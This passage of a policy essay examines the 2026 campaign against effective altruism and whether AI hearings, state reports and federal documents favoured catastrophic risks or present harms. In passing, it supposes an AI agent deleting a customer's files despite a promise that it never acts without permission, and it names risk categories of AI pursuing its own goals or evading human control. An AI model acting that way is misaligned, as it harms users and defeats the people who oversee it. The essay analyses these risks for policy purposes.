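Anthropic's leaders replied that the label did not fit them. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization." The movement's history does not support the memo either, since Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded effective altruism in Oxford.

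These denials refute the claim that Amodei founded effective altruism, but the movement's ideas may well have helped to shape Anthropic. The company's early staff and funders had ties to the movement, and Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. Curi and Caputo describe the company as trying to distance itself from the movement, which it had a commercial reason to do before selling shares to the public.

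Another reply is that the worry had spread far beyond effective altruists. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from a group called Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Effective altruists had played a part in the group's origins, and some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a front for wealthy donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Timnit Gebru had answered Yoshua Bengio's warnings in much the same way in 2023. It is reasonable to ask who paid for the campaign, but the answer would not explain why Bannon signed.

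Critics of the campaign made their own accusation of distraction, saying that the attacks on EA drew attention away from the public's growing concern about AI. Forlini thinks opponents of regulation used culture-war rhetoric to discredit that concern before it could lead to legislation. EA was a convenient target because 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left, and some in the movement had advocated open borders. But writers on the left were also criticising EA, and a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

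### What changed in policy

By the time the campaign began, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most prominent included Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and the rival proposal from Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune. By 28 September, as the Senate entered its last week before the election, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass was a weak one on AI's effect on household electricity bills, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

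The campaign's organizers wanted Congress not to act, but they may not have caused its inaction. The Senate had about three weeks between Amodei's essay and its break, and Congress seldom passes a complicated law that quickly. House leaders had also signalled that they would wait until after the election.

The critique had a better chance to change policy in the spring. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which alarmed White House officials enough that they considered checking advanced models before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews in an order he signed in June. Basu attributes the change to the argument that three months is a very long time in AI and that a delay would help China catch up, although Trump's allies were also raising doubts about Humans First in the weeks before the order.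 Sacks was among those who argued against the delay, but he also believed the charges against EA, so his motives are hard to separate.

After September the administration became more involved in overseeing AI. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before. The task force was to consult groups including AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The choice of an intelligence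 chief suggests that the president took some of the dangers seriously, although a task force can promote an industry as well as police it.

The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, had begun its own inquiry that summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

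The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertises that its AI agent never acts without permission, and the agent then deletes a customer's files, the commission can ask whether the company misled the customer. It does not have to decide whether AI might one day kill everybody. Wimbish and Dayen had wanted something close to this when they asked why the government did not just use existing laws.

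An inquiry into broken safety promises could lead companies to make fewer promises, because a company that promises little about safety has less to answer for. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

The inquiry began in the summer, so the September campaign cannot have caused it. Officials may have welcomed another way to put pressure on Anthropic, but OpenAI also received a subpoena.

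### What the poll and the election can show

Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and she thinks hostility to AI "seems to have *grown*" since the campaign started. The poll can't show growth without an earlier one that asked the same question. The 63% also combines people who are mildly uneasy with people who expect a disaster, and its size can depend on how many milder answers the pollster offered.

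The interview dates matter even more, because Forlini's article appeared nine days after Trump's first posts. Anyone who answered before 14 September could have been reacting to Coxon and Amodei but not to the campaign. Later answers would reflect both, and the share might have been even higher without the campaign. The campaign could also have made Americans dislike effective altruists while they became more afraid of AI, so a poll about effective altruism itself would better test whether the attacks had damaged the movement. No pollster seems to have published one.

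Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, by WilmerHale's count. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that supporters of AI regulation did well and that members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules.

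The result does not show that voters rejected the attacks on effective altruism. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters had other reasons to be unhappy with Trump. Even the moderator of *All-In* often criticised him over Iran and inflation. WilmerHale calls AI a newly prominent issue but says that many factors appear to have driven the results. Candidates who raised AI mostly talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which hardly came up in the argument over effective altruism. These candidates came from both parties, so a vote for a critic of AI was not necessarily a vote against Trump's position.

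Researchers could test whether the campaign backfired by comparing Republicans who repeated the attacks on EA with similar Republicans who did not. National seat totals don't distinguish between the two groups. The attacks may also have had an audience besides voters, such as Republican legislators or the donors behind the $100 million-plus operation that Sacks had endorsed to promote Trump's AI agenda in the midterms.

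### A defence of existing policy

No other case shows the critique more clearly in policy debate, since officials attacked effective altruism by name while arguing against AI regulation. But the timing is evidence against the critique having caused their opposition to regulation, which predated the September 2026 campaign. In January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, Trump announced a $500 billion investment in AI alongside Altman. His administration then worked to block state and federal limits on the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*. By December 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described his views on AI as, in effect, Republican orthodoxy.

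Investors who opposed new limits got what they wanted from Congress in September, though not from the FTC. Scholars of present harms would have liked the administration to focus on discrimination or surveillance, but it did not. Populists such as Bannon had asked the president to approve new models before release, but got a weaker order.

Rivalry with China explains the administration's position better than any view of EA does, and officials usually gave it as their reason. According to Forlini, they also feared that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that depended heavily on AI companies. Investors also had unusual access to the president, since two of the four regular *All-In* hosts, Sacks and David Friedberg, sat on his science council. The critique mainly helped officials defend a policy they already had against a sudden challenge from the industry's leaders.

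The campaign may affect legislation later. Londono points out that any AI bill from the new Congress will have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Basu reports a fear inside AI laboratories that people will come to see warnings of catastrophe as anti-Trump politics. If Republicans who supported safety testing before September 2026 vote against it in 2027 and cite effective altruism as their reason, that would be much stronger evidence of the campaign's influence than anything it had produced by December.

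## What counts of hearings, laws and committee reports show

The cases so far depend on particular senators, bills and memos, and a memorable quotation can easily seem more important than it was. Several research teams have instead coded whole sets of documents by the risks or ideas they contain. None set out to test the origins critique, but their results help show how lawmakers divided their attention and whether catastrophic risks crowded out present harms.

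### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six Oversight of AI hearings that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She coded the transcripts in passages of about three lines and looked for ideas that industry representatives and senators shared. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the nation's interests and values by building it.

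Leach writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but her own list has 21 witnesses. She labels eight as technology industry and three others, including Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, as both industry and research. Industry's share of the witnesses is therefore 38% without those three and 52% with them.

Her best evidence that senators took up the industry's ideas is that Blumenthal left out a caveat Sam Altman had given. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". Elsewhere, the order of events supports her argument less. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before a witness from Nvidia used the same image. Senators and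 companies clearly shared some assumptions, but the senators did not necessarily get them from the witnesses.

Leach agrees with scholars of present harms that the hearings neglected discrimination and environmental damage. However, she mainly blames promises of future benefits rather than talk of extinction, because those promises made present damage seem worth accepting. Even Stuart Russell, who came to warn about AI, put the value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more. The belief that AI is unstoppable also worked against people who fear a catastrophe. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

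She does not count how often senators raised each risk. The hearing titles give a rough indication. One was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. None referred to catastrophe, although the July 2023 hearing covered it at length.

### Eighteen state reports

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees on AI and that 18 had published reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. They counted every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and sorted the risks under the 24 headings of a list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI risk repository* (2024) describes the list, which draws on 1,725 entries in 74 documents. Migineishvili and colleagues used an earlier version, based on 65 documents, for their sample of the research literature.

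The table gives the percentage of papers and of state reports that mentioned some of these risks.

| Risk | Research papers | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63 | 61 |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17 | 50 |
| Lack of transparency | 33 | 50 |
| Power centralisation | 41 | 16 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57 | 16 |
| Loss of human agency | 33 | 5 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48 | 0 |

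A chi-squared test shows whether such differences are larger than chance would normally produce. It compares the actual number of mentions of each risk with the number expected if reports and papers had the same mix of risks. The full table implies about 640 mentions, of which 109, or 17%, came from state reports. About 30 papers mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so the expected number of mentions in state reports was about five (17% of 30), but there were none. The test squares this gap and divides it by the expected number (25 ÷ 5 = 5), then does the same for every risk in both groups and adds up the results. The total was 40.04, and chance alone would produce a total that large only about 15 times in 1,000.

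Residuals show which risks account for the difference. A residual is the gap between the actual and expected number of mentions, divided by the square root of the expected number. For AI pursuing its own goals, it is about −2.2. Migineishvili and colleagues treated residuals above 1.28 or below −1.28 as notable. By that standard, the committees mentioned three risks less than expected: AI pursuing its own goals, weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of human agency. They mentioned unequal performance and lack of transparency more than expected. The researchers conclude that the committees significantly underemphasised severe but unlikely scenarios.

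The evidence is good for AI pursuing its own goals but weaker for weapons and cyberattacks. A cut-off of 1.28 is lenient, and several of the 24 risks could pass it by chance. At the more usual 1.96, only AI pursuing its own goals and unequal performance would pass. Unequal performance also contributes most to the total. Without it, the total would fall to about 29, and the overall difference would no longer be statistically significant. The committees therefore differed most from the literature in giving extra attention to unequal performance, a present harm.

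This is evidence against the distraction argument, at least in the states. Most of the reports came out after the extinction statement of May 2023, yet 11 of the 18 mention discrimination and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals. But the reports also leave out much that concerns scholars of present harms. Only three each mention the concentration of power and the environmental damage that AI causes. The committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and named no risks in agriculture. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. As in the Senate hearings, enthusiasm for AI and the presence of companies are at least as likely as fear of extinction to have limited attention to present harms.

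The reports were also a poor guide to later laws. California and Illinois, both among the 18 states, later regulated catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California's SB 53 even covers a model that evades human control.

### Laws and rules sorted by risk

Counts of the risks that laws mention can be much higher than counts of the risks they impose duties to address. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) coded two EU laws, President Biden's executive order and five Chinese regulations. At the level of detail used to compare governments, it found 23 categories of risk in the EU laws, 23 in the Chinese regulations and 20 in the order. But only seven of the EU's 23 came with binding requirements, and many of the others appeared only in recitals. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Donald Trump has revoked the order and the EU has amended its AI Act.

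The study is also a poor test of attention to catastrophe. It based its categories partly on companies' rules for users and excluded the policies in which companies describe when a model would be too dangerous to release. None of its four main headings was for existential risk. When Allaham and colleagues used the same scheme to classify news, they added a category for existential risk.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent mapping and a much larger one, covering 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored them against MIT's 24 risks. A brief mention was a few sentences at most, while good coverage was usually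 a paragraph or more describing specific measures.

Security flaws in AI systems appeared in the most documents, 332, and unreliable performance appeared in 261. Dangerous capabilities appeared in 123 documents and discrimination in 87, but the numbers that covered them well were close, at 40 and 37. AI pursuing its own goals and environmental harm each appeared in 38. Federal policy addressed catastrophic risks, but ordinary security and reliability got more attention than either side's main concerns.

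These figures are approximate. The researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tended to record a risk where a document only used the language of governance. "Governance failure" appears to be among the most covered risks, but the repository's *AI Governance Map* rejects that result because the model misapplied the category.

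AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Civil rights law, for example, prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not the employer uses software, but it would not appear in the count. Few older laws deal with a model that resists its developers' control. The count therefore probably understates how much the government does about present harms.

### What specialists put first

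For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 specialists completed them all. The specialists estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, the panel put that chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

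The table compares the five risks that the panel rated most severe with the attention they received in the two American studies.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents mentioning it (of 684) | Federal documents with good coverage | State reports mentioning it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 | 2 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 48 | 3 |
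| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 | 1 | 3 |
| Competitive race to build AI | 16.6% | 251 | 41 | 1 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 | 8 |

Lawmakers and specialists differ most clearly over the concentration of power. Nearly a quarter of the panel chose it as one of their three greatest concerns, placing it second only to weapons and cyberattacks, but just one federal document covered it well. Many critics of the AI industry and some people who fear catastrophe care about it, so its neglect is hard to explain as a victory of one side over the other. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid such subjects because the subjects affect many groups and require agreement about who should benefit.

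The panel's percentages need more caution than its ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The study's contributors, many of whom were panellists, include staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Foundation, which would matter to someone who distrusts the movements behind AI risk concern. But they also include people from IBM, Cisco and many universities, and the panel's main concerns included disinformation as well as dangerous capabilities. Financial losses of $100 billion would also be enough to count as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction.

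### Why counts do not show influence

A count of mentions can miss the most important changes. Discrimination appears in every version of the EU's code of practice, so counting mentions would not show that the drafters removed it from the list of compulsory risks. Counts also give documents the same weight when their importance differs. For example, the federal study counts a bill that died in committee the same as an executive order.

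The counts also depend on the purpose of each hearing or report. A state committee studying whether its agencies should use chatbots has little reason to discuss an AI that escapes control, while a senator may invite witnesses because they fear one. A difference in how often the two discuss that risk may reflect their purposes rather than their beliefs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the critique, which would require a comparison with lawmakers or bills that the critique did not affect. The studies did not record whether lawmakers had encountered the critique, and Hung and colleagues combine data from the end of Trump's first term, Biden's presidency and the start of Trump's second term without giving yearly figures.

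### A before-and-after comparison

The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism is a good case to study because it began on a known date in September 2026 and targeted some AI rules more than others. Researchers could follow state legislators who voted on AI bills before the campaign and will vote on them again in 2027. They would compare votes on safety rules for the most advanced models, which officials blamed on effective altruists, with votes on rules protecting children from chatbots, which officials mostly did not blame on them. The table uses invented figures for the share of legislators voting in favour.

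| Party and type of bill | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, advanced models | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Republicans, children and chatbots | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Democrats, advanced models | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Democrats, children and chatbots | 85% | 83% | −2 points |

Republican support falls for both kinds of bill, which suggests a general turn against AI rules. But it falls ten points more for the bills the campaign attacked, while Democratic support shows no such difference. Those extra ten points are the estimated effect of the campaign. The estimate is credible only if the gap in support between the two kinds of bill was steady for some years before the campaign, and if the bills are about as strict as the earlier ones, since weaker bills attract more votes.

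The researchers should also record what each new law requires, scoring a mention, a study, a duty to disclose and a ban separately. That would show whether fewer duties for advanced models led to more duties concerning discrimination, as scholars of present harms would want, or to fewer rules of any kind. The scorers should not know a bill's date or sponsor, so that their expectations don't affect the scores.

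Even if there were a clear ten-point effect, Republicans might have abandoned a bill because Trump opposed it, not because of its links to effective altruists. An experiment with legislative staff could separate the two explanations. All of them would read the same bill summary and learn that the president opposed the bill, but a randomly chosen half would also read that effective altruists had funded its supporters. If both halves gave the same voting advice, the president's opposition would be the better explanation for the lost votes.
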